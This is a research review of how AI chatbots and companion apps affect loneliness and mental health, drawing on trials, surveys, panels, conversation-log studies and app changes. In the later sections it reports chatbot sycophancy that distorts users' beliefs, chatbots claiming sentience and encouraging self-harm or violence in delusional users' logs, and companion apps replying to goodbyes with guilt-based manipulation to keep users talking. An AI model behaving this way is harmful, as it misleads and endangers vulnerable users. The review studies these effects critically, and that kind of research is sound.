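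Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues tested whether daily conversations with a chatbot help over a longer period. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), they randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to text a random fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, and chatting with the AI did no more to reduce loneliness than writing in the journal.

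According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to listen actively, validate emotions and express care without judging. Both texting groups exchanged about eight to ten messages a day. De Freitas objects that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier sessions, but memory had little effect in Kirk and colleagues' trial, so this probably matters less than it seems. His stronger point is that a fellow student can introduce you to friends and may become one. Because of that advantage, the trial does not show that a person's messages are more comforting than a chatbot's.

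In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) paid people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle, and checked compliance with time-stamped screenshots. The games proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. Among the 155 of 183 participants who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the perceived effect on relationships.

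On days 7 and 14, Replika users expressed a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to than the players did (about 1.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5). The difference had disappeared by day 21. The chatbot may have made people more interested in company, as a secure base would, or left them feeling that they lacked it.

People who saw Replika as more humanlike also thought it had affected their relationships more, mostly for the better. But seeing it as humanlike was not significantly linked to their scores on a separate questionnaire about social health. Users' own accounts of how a companion chatbot has affected their social lives may therefore be unreliable. How humanlike people found Replika was not randomly assigned, so a generally sociable or optimistic outlook could explain why the same people saw it as humanlike and reported larger effects.

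### The trials compared

| Trial | Length | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Warm or cold versions of one model | Separation distress, emotional and social health | More distress with warm versions, no clear difference in health |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Text or voice, and type of conversation | Loneliness, socialising, dependence, problematic use | No significant effect of assigned conditions |
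| Fréget and colleagues | 4 weeks | Usual behaviour | Loneliness, life satisfaction, dinners alone | All worse with daily AI conversations |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | A one-day break from AI | Loneliness, contact in person | Less loneliness and more contact after the longer break |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | Loneliness, social health | No significant difference |
| Li and colleagues | 2 weeks | A human peer, or a journal | Loneliness | Lower only with the human peer |
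| De Freitas and colleagues | One session to 1 week | Another person, videos, journaling or nothing | Loneliness straight after use | Brief relief, similar to talking to a person |

Some of the differences between these results come from the size of the trials. Fréget and colleagues planned to finish with about 4,000 people in each group, enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. By the same formula, Fang and colleagues' trial could reliably detect a difference between text and one of the voices only if it was about 0.22 or more. The figure is about 0.40 for Li and colleagues and 0.45 for Guingrich and Graziano. Adjusting for people's starting scores lowers these figures, but not enough to match the French trial. The smaller trials would almost certainly have missed a rise in loneliness as small as the French trial was designed to detect, so their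 findings of "no significant difference" are not much reassurance.

A trial with thousands of people can also detect effects too small for any individual to notice, and the consistency of the French results does not show how large they are. The trials do rule out, at least for typical adults, a large average effect on mental health, good or bad, within a month of using a chatbot for a few minutes a day.

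### What a month with volunteers can miss

An average can hide serious harm to a few people. If a warm chatbot left 4 per cent of its users worse off by a full standard deviation and had no effect on anyone else, average emotional health would fall by 0.04 standard deviations. That drop is within the confidence interval Kirk and colleagues report for their finding of "no effect".

Crises are rarer still. Suppose chatbots triggered a crisis in 1 of every 10,000 users each month. Among a million users, that would be 100 people a month, but a month-long trial of 2,000 would have only an 18 per cent chance of including even one. If it did include one, the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot was responsible, since people also have crises without chatbots. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to report harm, and people used it only for technical problems. Even with no reports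 of harm among about 2,000 participants, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 670.

The people at greatest risk, such as those in the early stages of psychosis, are also unlikely to sign up for a trial with four weeks of questionnaires. In Kirk and colleagues' main study, 4 per cent of participants (about 80 people) were already using AI daily for companionship or emotional support, and they were spread across five doses, two topics and two memory conditions. And ethics boards require safeguards that ordinary users don't have, such as monitoring and a careful explanation at the end.

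Participants also talked to the chatbot for only 1.75 to 3.5 hours over the whole month, in 21 conversations of 5 to 10 minutes, while some Replika users talk to their companion for hours in a day. Unlike the grieving man, who chose his own chatbot and thought he could keep it, participants used one that researchers had chosen and knew when the conversations would end.

Displacement may be too slow for these trials to measure in full. If a chatbot reduced the time someone spent with friends by 1 per cent each month, few trials could detect the change after four weeks, but after a year the loss would be about 11 per cent, and some friends might have stopped calling. The French trial suggests that some displacement happens quickly, but does not show whether it continues, levels off or reverses once the novelty wears off.

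Year-long panels can follow people for long enough, but they don't assign use at random. A year-long version of the French trial would do both, though it would be hard to justify asking thousands of people to keep up a habit that had made others lonelier within a month. Researchers could more easily extend Zhao and colleagues' design by asking a random half of willing heavy users to cut down for six months and counting how often people in each group see their friends.

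## Surveys and panels that follow users over time

Surveys can include people that month-long trials tend to miss, such as those who already talk to an AI companion for hours a day. A single survey can show how many people use AI for emotional support and how they say they feel. A panel, which surveys the same people again months or years later, can also show how their use and well-being change.

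### How many people use AI for company or support

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) classed 27 per cent of American adults who use the internet as AI companion users. The polling firm YouGov screened 4,031 people for the study in May 2026. Elon University's *Elon research on Americans' use of AI companions* gives the figure as 27 per cent of Americans.

Companion users were defined as people who had used AI for at least one of seven purposes in the previous six months. Of these users, 66 per cent reported using it for amusement or entertainment, one of the seven purposes. Fewer had discussed their feelings with AI (32 per cent), turned to it when lonely (20 per cent) or used it for romantic chat (9 per cent). These last three groups make up about 9, 5 and 2 per cent of all adults who use the internet.

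Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, describes a study in the journal *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking* in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or similar help. Among users in severe psychological distress, almost half had.

The figures for young people are higher. A nationally representative survey that Robb and Mann published through Common Sense Media in 2025 found that roughly three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, and more than half used one at least a few times a month (cited in Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Living with AI Companions*). In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people around the world, 33 per cent said they had an AI companion (reported in Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

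| Survey | People counted | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainie and Husser | US adults who use the internet | Any of seven uses in six months, including entertainment | 27% |
| Rainie and Husser | US adults who use the internet | Using AI when lonely, in six months | about 5% |
| Study described by Gawel | Adults who use generative AI | Using it for help with mental health | nearly a third |
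| Common Sense Media | US teenagers | Having ever used an AI companion | about three-quarters |
| Common Sense Media | US teenagers | Using one at least a few times a month | more than half |
| Gallup | Young people around the world | Having an AI companion | 33% |

### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimates vary partly because they are percentages of different groups. A third of people who use generative AI is less than a third of all adults, because some adults don't use it. The ages of the people surveyed also affect the estimates. In Rainie and Husser's survey, 36 per cent of people aged 18 to 29 counted as companion users, compared with 14 per cent of those aged 65 and over.

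Most of the remaining difference between the figures comes from what people had to have done to be counted. A teenager who tried a companion app once out of curiosity has "used" one, but probably wouldn't say that she "has" one. The few surveys that ask about frequent emotional use report much lower figures, as with the 4 per cent of daily users in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

The share of people who describe AI as a friend can vary with the question, even within one survey. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), which summarises the same American survey, 31 per cent of companion users said they considered AI a friend. But when Rainie and Husser offered them three descriptions of the relationship, only 17 per cent chose "somewhat like a friend or confidante", while 38 per cent chose a middle option, a tool with which they sometimes had friendly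 conversations.

Among the American companion users, 77 per cent often or sometimes felt better after using AI and 16 per cent felt worse. If they could no longer talk to it about personal matters, 24 per cent would miss it a lot and 36 per cent would not miss it at all. Seven per cent said it sometimes made them feel lonely. These answers usefully describe how a conversation feels, but they do not count the people harmed. Participants in the French trial also found their conversations pleasant, and they ended the month lonelier than the control group.

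More people report relying too much on AI for thinking than report feeling bad after using it. Rainie and Anderson (2026) found in *Human Purpose in Peril* that 39 per cent of American adults who use language models felt they were growing overly dependent on them for answers, and 51 per cent said they were being lazy or taking easy shortcuts at least some of the time. These self-reports may include people who have given up only tedious work, and may miss people who rely on AI far too much without noticing.

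### Distress that comes first

The survey that Gawel describes illustrates why a link between chatbot use and poor mental health is hard to interpret. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 people who use generative AI are in severe distress, and that 50 of them use it for support, as do 270 of the other 900. Overall, 32 per cent would then use it for support, which is close to the real figure.

In this example, 50 of the 320 people who use AI for support are in severe distress (about 16 per cent), as are another 50 of the 680 who don't (about 7 per cent). Severe distress is about twice as common among the users, even though AI has harmed nobody. This is reverse causation, in which distress leads to chatbot use rather than resulting from it. A survey that questions people only once would find the same percentages if AI had caused the whole difference.

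Panels reduce this problem. Many researchers analyse them with a cross-lagged model, which uses measurements of two things at two or more times. For loneliness and chatbot use, its simplest form is a pair of equations:

later loneliness = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier use

later use = c × earlier use + d × earlier loneliness

If b is above zero, heavy users became lonelier than light users who had started out equally lonely. If d is above zero, lonelier people later used chatbots more than less lonely people who had started with the same level of use. Both can be above zero, in which case loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other.

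The model can therefore separate people who were already lonely from people who became lonely later, but it doesn't establish whether the chatbot caused the change. A student whose social anxiety is getting worse may stay in and talk to a chatbot, then lose touch with her friends some months later. Because her use came before her loneliness, she would push b above zero, but the anxiety might have caused both.

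The timing of the surveys also matters. If a man moves to a new city in October, starts talking to a chatbot in November and is lonely by December, researchers who survey him only in January and December of that year can't tell whether the chatbot use or the loneliness came first. With three or more surveys, they can compare each person with their own average, which removes the influence of stable differences such as lifelong shyness, but not of changes such as a worsening illness or a move to a new city.

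### A year with Character.AI

Zhang and colleagues followed American adults who used Character.AI, a platform where people talk to fictional characters, romantic partners, mentors and other invented personas. They surveyed 1,182 users and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. All had used the platform for more than a month and had talked to at least three characters.

The researchers measured engagement in three ways. Interaction intensity combined the time people spent using the chatbots and their responses to statements such as that they would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared. Companionship use was how much people treated the chatbots as company, and self-disclosure was how freely they felt they could confide in them. Well-being was the average of six answers on a seven-point scale, covering life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support.

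Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people who were more engaged at the end of the year had slightly lower well-being, after adjusting for their well-being at the start. Zhang and colleagues multiplied these two associations to estimate how strongly early engagement was related to later well-being through continued engagement. The result was −0.03 standard deviations for interaction intensity and −0.02 for both companionship use and self-disclosure. For someone whose intensity was one standard deviation above average, −0.03 is a difference of about 0.04 points on the seven-point scale, which is too small to notice. The companionship result was statistically significant when a language model classified people's descriptions of their relationships, but not when people rated their own use.

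Engagement at the start had no clear direct link with well-being a year later (−0.03 for intensity, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.13 to 0.06). This estimate holds later engagement constant, so it would exclude any harm chatbots do by keeping people engaged. Adding the direct and indirect links gives a total of about −0.06, which is still small.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the link is mainly explained by less time spent with people in person, as the displacement hypothesis predicts, but their estimates support a weaker claim.

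| Engagement at follow-up | Link with time in person | Link with well-being through time in person | Remaining link with well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction intensity | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship use | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Time in person accounts for only about 30 per cent of each total. The remaining links were larger but not statistically significant, which may be because the sample was too small. Among the 331 people who still used chatbots, the remaining link for intensity was −0.11 and clearly significant. Something other than lost time with people probably matters too, either an effect of the chatbots or a difference between heavy users and other people.

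A larger problem is that Zhang and colleagues measured later engagement, time in person and later well-being in the same survey. They did not measure time in person at the start, so they can't show that it fell. They also did not estimate whether people with low well-being went on to use chatbots more, which is path d in the equations above. The man who moved to a new city would fit their results, since in December he would report using chatbots a lot, seeing few people and feeling low.

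They tried to address the timing by simulating how much people might have used chatbots between the two surveys. The link between use and well-being stayed negative throughout, but it weakened as simulated use got closer to what people had reported at the start. That would happen if low well-being late in the year was driving use late in the year, but also if recent use matters more than older use.

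### The people who did not come back

Only 37 per cent of the original participants completed the second survey. Nearly all of the others were no longer active on Prolific, the platform that recruited them, so most did not leave out of annoyance with the study. But those who returned had lower well-being at the start and had used chatbots less intensively than those who did not.

The panel understates the harm if the heaviest users fared worst and dropped out, and overstates it if the people who dropped out were doing well and busy with other things. Zhang and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction for dropout, which helps account for differences they had measured but can't show how the 743 people who left were doing.

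Dropout also makes the averages misleading. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the second figure covers only the people who returned, who had been less happy than the full group to begin with.

About a quarter of those who returned to the survey (108 of 439) had stopped using chatbots, though the more intensive users were more likely to continue. Among those who kept using them, the number whose descriptions of the relationship included companionship rose from 173 to 217. Some people may have drifted into companionship, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. But the comparison leaves out those who quit, who may have included people who found the chatbots unrewarding as company.

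### Which comes first

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), a panel study in *Psychological Science*, examines both directions. Zhang and colleagues list it among the studies that associate companion use with greater loneliness. The meta-analysis of 21 papers mentioned earlier found a positive relationship in each direction. It is therefore plausible that lonely people turn to chatbots, become a little lonelier, and turn to them again.

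In *AI Technology Panic* (2024), Huang, Lai and colleagues surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice and classed 17 per cent as dependent on AI the first time and 24 per cent the second. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but not the reverse. Adolescents with more mental health problems seemed to become dependent partly because they used AI to escape or to socialise. Using it for entertainment or practical tasks did not explain the link.

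AI tools were spreading quickly at the time, giving more adolescents the chance to become dependent, so the rise from 17 to 24 per cent is not good evidence of damage. The study is better evidence that troubled adolescents are drawn to AI than that AI is harmless to them. Two surveys could have missed a small or slow effect, and the chatbots of 2024 and earlier were much less capable than today's.

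The evidence that loneliness and distress lead to chatbot use has to come mostly from panels, because researchers can't randomly make people lonely for months. They can randomly assign chatbot use, however, so the French and American trials are better evidence than any panel that using chatbots can make people lonelier. The average effects look modest in both directions.

### Users who do well and users at risk

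Most young people with an AI companion also have a close friend. About 93 per cent of the young people in the Gallup survey had at least one strong in-person friendship, according to Gault, and 33 per cent had an AI companion. Even if everyone without such a friendship had a companion, at least 26 per cent of those surveyed would have both. Among the American companion users, 59 per cent would rather talk to friends and family, and 11 per cent to AI.

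Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted 467 British and American adults who used AI socially into five groups, from people who treated it as an object to people with an intimate bond. Those with closer bonds felt much more cared for and connected, but the groups differed only slightly in loneliness. People could have a deep bond without believing that the AI had feelings. Sahandi and Banks cite an earlier classification of companion chatbot users that includes "well-adjusted moderate" users alongside lonely and socially challenged ones.

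Part of the difference between users may come from their past experience with chatbots. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, asked 110 people who already had AI companions to talk to a new, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, they were coming to see it more as they saw their own companions. This suggests that some users who lose a chatbot could quickly rebuild much of the bond with another, although they might not get as much comfort from the new one even if they see it similarly.

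Loneliness alone does not identify who is at risk. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study that linked AI companion use with higher well-being, most strongly among very lonely people. It also cites research linking lower well-being with intensive companion use, high self-disclosure and weak support from other people. Both findings could hold if occasional use comforts lonely people while heavy use accompanies isolation. Differences between countries, products or respondents could also explain the contrast.

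The most consistent warning signs are intensive emotional use, few supportive relationships and existing distress. In Rainie and Husser's survey, 29 per cent of the least sociable companion users turned to AI when lonely, compared with 15 per cent of the most sociable. The evidence for these signs comes mostly from surveys that questioned people only once. The evidence on teenagers is even weaker. Surveys show that many use AI companions, but Zhang and colleagues' panel included only adults.

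A doctor or teacher can act on a warning sign without knowing its cause. If someone has few friends and spends every evening with a chatbot, it makes sense to ask how they are, and to be careful about telling them to give it up before they have anyone else to talk to.

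## Conversation records and app changes observed in use

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit about their chatbot use. Companies also have records of what users, including heavy users and people in crisis, typed or said. These records show how people behave when no researcher has given them a task. But they don't show how the same people would have fared without the chatbot, and they rarely show what happened after a conversation ended.

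### How OpenAI classified emotional conversations

For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab analysed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading them. They had a language model answer up to 25 questions about each conversation. Five were broad, covering signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence. If the model answered yes to one of these, it went on to more specific questions, such as whether the user sought support or whether ChatGPT called the user by a pet name.

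The team concentrated on voice conversations, which it expected to be more emotional. In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 conversations, most of the signs appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice as in text. The researchers then compared randomly chosen voice users with "power users", who were among the 1,000 heaviest voice users on at least one day.

Even among the power users, emotional use was concentrated in a small group. For most signs of emotional use, the majority of about 6,000 English-speaking power users showed them in fewer than 1 per cent of their conversations, or never. In the top tenth, about 600 people, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. All of these users were selected for heavy use, so the study can't be used to estimate what share of all ChatGPT users show the signs this often.

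Over the three months of the study, the share of conversations with emotional signs stayed level or fell for most power users but rose for a minority. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT's behaviour or an event in those users' lives, such as a bereavement, caused the rise.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab presented the results together in *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI published the classifiers' questions, so other researchers can use them on their own conversation data, but they can't check the classifiers' answers against the original conversations. A survey of about 400 of the users gives the classifiers some independent support, because those who considered ChatGPT a friend also tended to show more emotional signs in their conversations.

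### Weekly counts of users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to about 1.2 million people in each of the first two groups and 560,000 in the third.

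These numbers are large enough to justify good crisis responses, but they don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Many of these users would have been in distress anyway, and some may have opened ChatGPT because they were. To estimate harm, researchers would need to know how common the same signs are among similar people who don't use it.

Small errors also matter when the signs are this rare. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged 1 in every 2,000 users, a flagged group of 1.2 million people would include about 400,000 false alarms. The method could also miss people who only hint at what they intend.

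The models and the number of users have changed since 2025, so the shares may have changed too. According to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026. The company still decides which signs to count and when to publish the results.

### Handing over judgement to Claude

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, led a study of a less visible problem, in which users let an AI system decide what is true, what is right or what to do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They rated the potential for harm in each of three categories as none, mild, moderate or severe. They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting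 a message Claude had written.

| What the user may hand over | Example of a severe case | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms that the government is plotting against the user | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Moral judgements | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 0.01% to 0.076% | None detected |
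| Decisions and actions | The user leaves many decisions in different areas of life to Claude | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

The rate of moderate or severe potential varied widely by topic. It was about 8 per cent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent in those about health, and under 1 per cent in those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all conversations. An average across all topics is therefore a poor guide for someone who mainly asks Claude about relationships.

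Claude distorted users' beliefs mostly through sycophancy. It endorsed what they already suspected, and they built on its answers. It seldom invented facts outright. Some users became convinced that relatives or intelligence services were watching them. In the cases with signs of actual harm, users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most still held the distorted beliefs. By contrast, people who had sent a partner or relative a message written by Claude often regretted it immediately, and commonly complained that "it wasn't me".

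Sharma and colleagues think their counts of actual harm are probably too low, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to report it. But classification errors could also make the counts too high. The team reports that over 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This measure counts a conversation as agreement even if a person rated it moderate and the model rated it severe, so the figures for severe cases are less certain than they might seem from the 95 per cent agreement.

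The rates are also per conversation, not per person. If severe cases were spread randomly across conversations, someone who had 300 conversations a year would have about a 20 per cent chance of at least one severe distortion of reality. If they came mostly from a small group of users, as emotional use of ChatGPT did, nearly everyone else would have a much lower risk. The study looked at each conversation separately, so its results don't show which is the case.

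### What users thought of those conversations

Claude users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that, in all three categories, users gave a thumbs up more often than average when a conversation had moderate or severe potential for harm. The thumbs-up rate was also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they seemed to have acted against their own values.

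These ratings support part of the theory that training on approval makes models sycophantic. A developer who trained a model only on thumbs up would reward some of the conversations most likely to mislead people. However, developers don't have to use raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues also used 360 invented prompts to test a preference model, which scores replies during training. Anthropic had trained this model to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. Choosing its highest-scoring replies did not much change how common harmful deference was.

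In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. It increased even within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the rise. Claude may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in it. The people who leave ratings may also have changed, in which case the trend might not apply to users in general.

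### Chat logs from people with delusions

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which received news coverage in March 2026, examines conversations between chatbots and delusional users. It covers 391,562 messages but only 19 users, all of whom reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many of these users came from a support group, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. Where the model was known, most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model that many of its users later campaigned to keep.

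The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots wrote, and used a language model to apply them. The model labelled 15.5 per cent of users' messages as showing signs of delusional thinking. Chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent of their messages, and attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 per cent. About half of the users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as one about travelling faster than light.

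More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages counted as sycophantic, but the definition was broad. One of its six codes, which applied to 36.3 per cent of chatbot messages, covers summarising what the user has just said to show understanding. Good listeners also do this, as did ELIZA. The chatbots' claims that a user's idea could change the world are better evidence of a problem, because they appeared in about a third of messages, far more often than a sensible friend would make them.

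Everyone in the study had come to harm, so it can't show how unusual these conversations were. Chatbots may have flattered thousands of equally heavy users who never became deluded. Comparing the participants' logs with those of such users, matched for hours of use and earlier mental health, would show which of the 28 codes distinguish the two groups. Moore cautiously told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals.

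In the logs of the spirals, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became much more likely to do the same and to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, after a romantic message from either side. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to bring it up.

Moore and colleagues checked the most serious messages by hand. They confirmed suicidal thoughts in 69 of the 81 messages the language model had flagged for them, but violent thoughts in only 82 of 133, which shows that a rare category can contain many false alarms. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56 per cent of the confirmed suicidal cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10 per cent. The paper is inconsistent about how often chatbots encouraged violent thoughts,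 giving a third in some places and 17 per cent in another. Even the lower figure is alarming, though it comes from very few people.

### Signs of over-reliance in companion chats

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, studied a less extreme group, adults who had donated their Character.AI or Replika conversations to research. Removing role-play left 114 chat histories from 110 people. Three to five human coders checked each history for 14 behaviours associated with emotional over-reliance, and separately for harm connected with the AI relationship.

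At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2 per cent of the histories, but many instances were mild. The most widespread was treating the chatbot as a real companion, as when one user asked about its life as a spy. Five users indicated that they did not need to talk to other people, and only one showed signs of returning compulsively. As with ChatGPT, a few people accounted for most of the behaviour, with 5 of the 114 histories containing 61 per cent of the messages that showed it.

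The coders found harm in 12 of the histories (10.5 per cent). Most of it was anger, sadness or other negative emotion, and six histories showed dependency. Nguyen and colleagues counted distress only if it was connected with the chatbot, so telling the chatbot about a bad day at work did not qualify. Half of the histories with usable dates covered a few hours or less. Such short records would rarely show slow harms such as losing touch with friends.

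The team also tested whether open language models could find the 14 behaviours automatically, and judged that at least one set-up did so satisfactorily for 12 of them. One in five test messages showed the behaviour in question. The behaviours are much rarer in real conversations, so a larger share of flagged messages there would be false alarms.

In about 140 of every 10,000 messages, for example, users turned to the AI for emotional support. Suppose a detector caught 90 per cent of these messages and wrongly flagged 2.5 per cent of the rest. Nine out of ten of its alarms would be right in the test, but in 10,000 real messages it would catch 126 true cases and raise about 247 false alarms, so two out of three alarms would be wrong. There might be fewer false alarms in real use, because half of the test messages that didn't seek emotional support were deliberately difficult. Still, a company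 that acted on every alarm would interrupt many people who were doing nothing unusual. Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding to repeated patterns instead.

### When a company changes the companion

None of these records can separate the effect of a chatbot from the reasons people use it. A natural experiment can help by using an event that researchers did not arrange, such as a company changing its app on a particular day. Users' moods did not cause the change, so if they worsen immediately afterwards and nothing else happened at the same time, the change is the likely cause.

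De Freitas and his co-authors used two such changes in their *Nature Human Behaviour* study of mourning, described in earlier sections. They classified 54,861 posts from the Replika and ChatGPT forums on Reddit, from the 30 days before and after each change. Boles reports the results.

| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Erotic role-play disappeared | GPT-5 arrived, reportedly colder and less sycophantic |
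| Warning | None | Announced in advance |
| Negative posts before | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that mention mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Replika made its change after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors, but the change also affected adults in other countries, some of whom felt that their companion had rejected them. Users of both apps wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else. According to De Freitas, users who wrote about the chatbot as an attachment figure were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to plead for the old version.

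Given the timing, the updates very likely caused the surge of negative posts. It's less clear how many people felt worse, because the mix of people posting may have changed. Suppose a forum had 100 posts before the Replika update, 13 of them negative. If the same people kept posting as before and 40 angry, previously silent users added one post each, the negative share would rise to 38 per cent. For ChatGPT, 19 extra negative posts per 100 would be enough. Reddit users also choose to post and, as Boles notes, are more likely than others to be heavy users.

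The 20 per cent figure for mental health is a share of posts about loss, not of Replika users. The classification was based on words such as "depressed" and "can't cope", and no clinician assessed the people who wrote the posts. Someone could mention depression because a chatbot once helped with it, without saying that the update made it worse.

The larger change on the Replika forum fits the theory that stronger bonds lead to stronger grief. But Replika's users also had no warning, and they lost a specific feature that some had paid for, so anger at the company may explain part of the difference. *AI Gossip* (2025) notes that the company later restored some erotic role-play for paying users. If those users recovered quickly while the others did not, that would be further evidence that losing the feature caused their distress.

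Thirty days of posts can show an acute reaction, but this report counts only lasting effects as psychological harm. Researchers could check whether the reaction lasts by following the same accounts for a year and comparing each person's posts with their earlier ones. A complete shutdown may be harder on users than an update. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study of the companion app Soulmate, whose closure left some users with grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping.

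### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the backlash led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o temporarily for paying users, before it announced that it would retire the model in February 2026. Under the slogan "#keep4o", users described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and called its successors cold and soulless.

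*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes users who compared the change to losing a friend. One called their companion Rui and insisted that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Another credited the model with saving them from anxiety and depression. These users wanted one particular companion and would not accept a new model with similar abilities, as attachment theory predicts. In Hwang and colleagues' study, by contrast, people began within weeks to see a new chatbot more as they saw their own companions.

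Other users managed to move their companion to the new model. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that 27 per cent of the community's discussions were about model updates and loss. One member who was grieving after GPT-5 arrived knew of people who had transferred their companions successfully, but doubted that their own transfer would work. Nobody knows what proportion succeeded, and those who did had less reason to post about it.

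Grief was only part of the campaign. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts by theme. About 30 per cent concerned users' experiences with GPT-4o or their trust in OpenAI, 11 per cent concerned the campaign itself and 10 per cent concerned users' rights and AI governance. People can object to losing a product they pay for without being attached to it, so the campaign's size is a poor measure of how many people were grieving.

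Companies could make such losses easier to bear. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) argues that users get no closure when a companion changes or disappears, and that no platform has deliberately designed an ending. It predicts that new rules will make such endings more frequent. Companies withdrew companions in China in 2026. Researchers who start measuring users' moods before an announced withdrawal could avoid many of the weaknesses of studying old Reddit posts.

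### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Some companion apps make it harder for users to leave, even for an evening. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined three sets of real conversations with chatbots and found that between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent included a farewell. Longer conversations were more likely to include one. An app can therefore often recognise when a user is about to leave.

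The team then tested six apps, saying goodbye to each one 200 times. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers judged whether the companion's reply used emotionally manipulative tactics, such as appealing to guilt, hinting at something the user would miss or role-playing physical restraint.

The paper's main figure, that 37 per cent of answers were manipulative, covers only five of the six apps. The rate was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.AI and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, gave no manipulative answers in 200 attempts. Including Flourish would lower the average to 31 per cent. Its results also show that a companion app can let people leave without manipulating them.

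This kind of audit can't show why the apps behave as they do. Profit is one possible motive, but the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters on three of the apps, and some of these characters may be clingy because their writers wanted them to be.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with a randomly chosen type of answer, after which people could leave or stay for up to 10 more minutes.

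| Chatbot's answer to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
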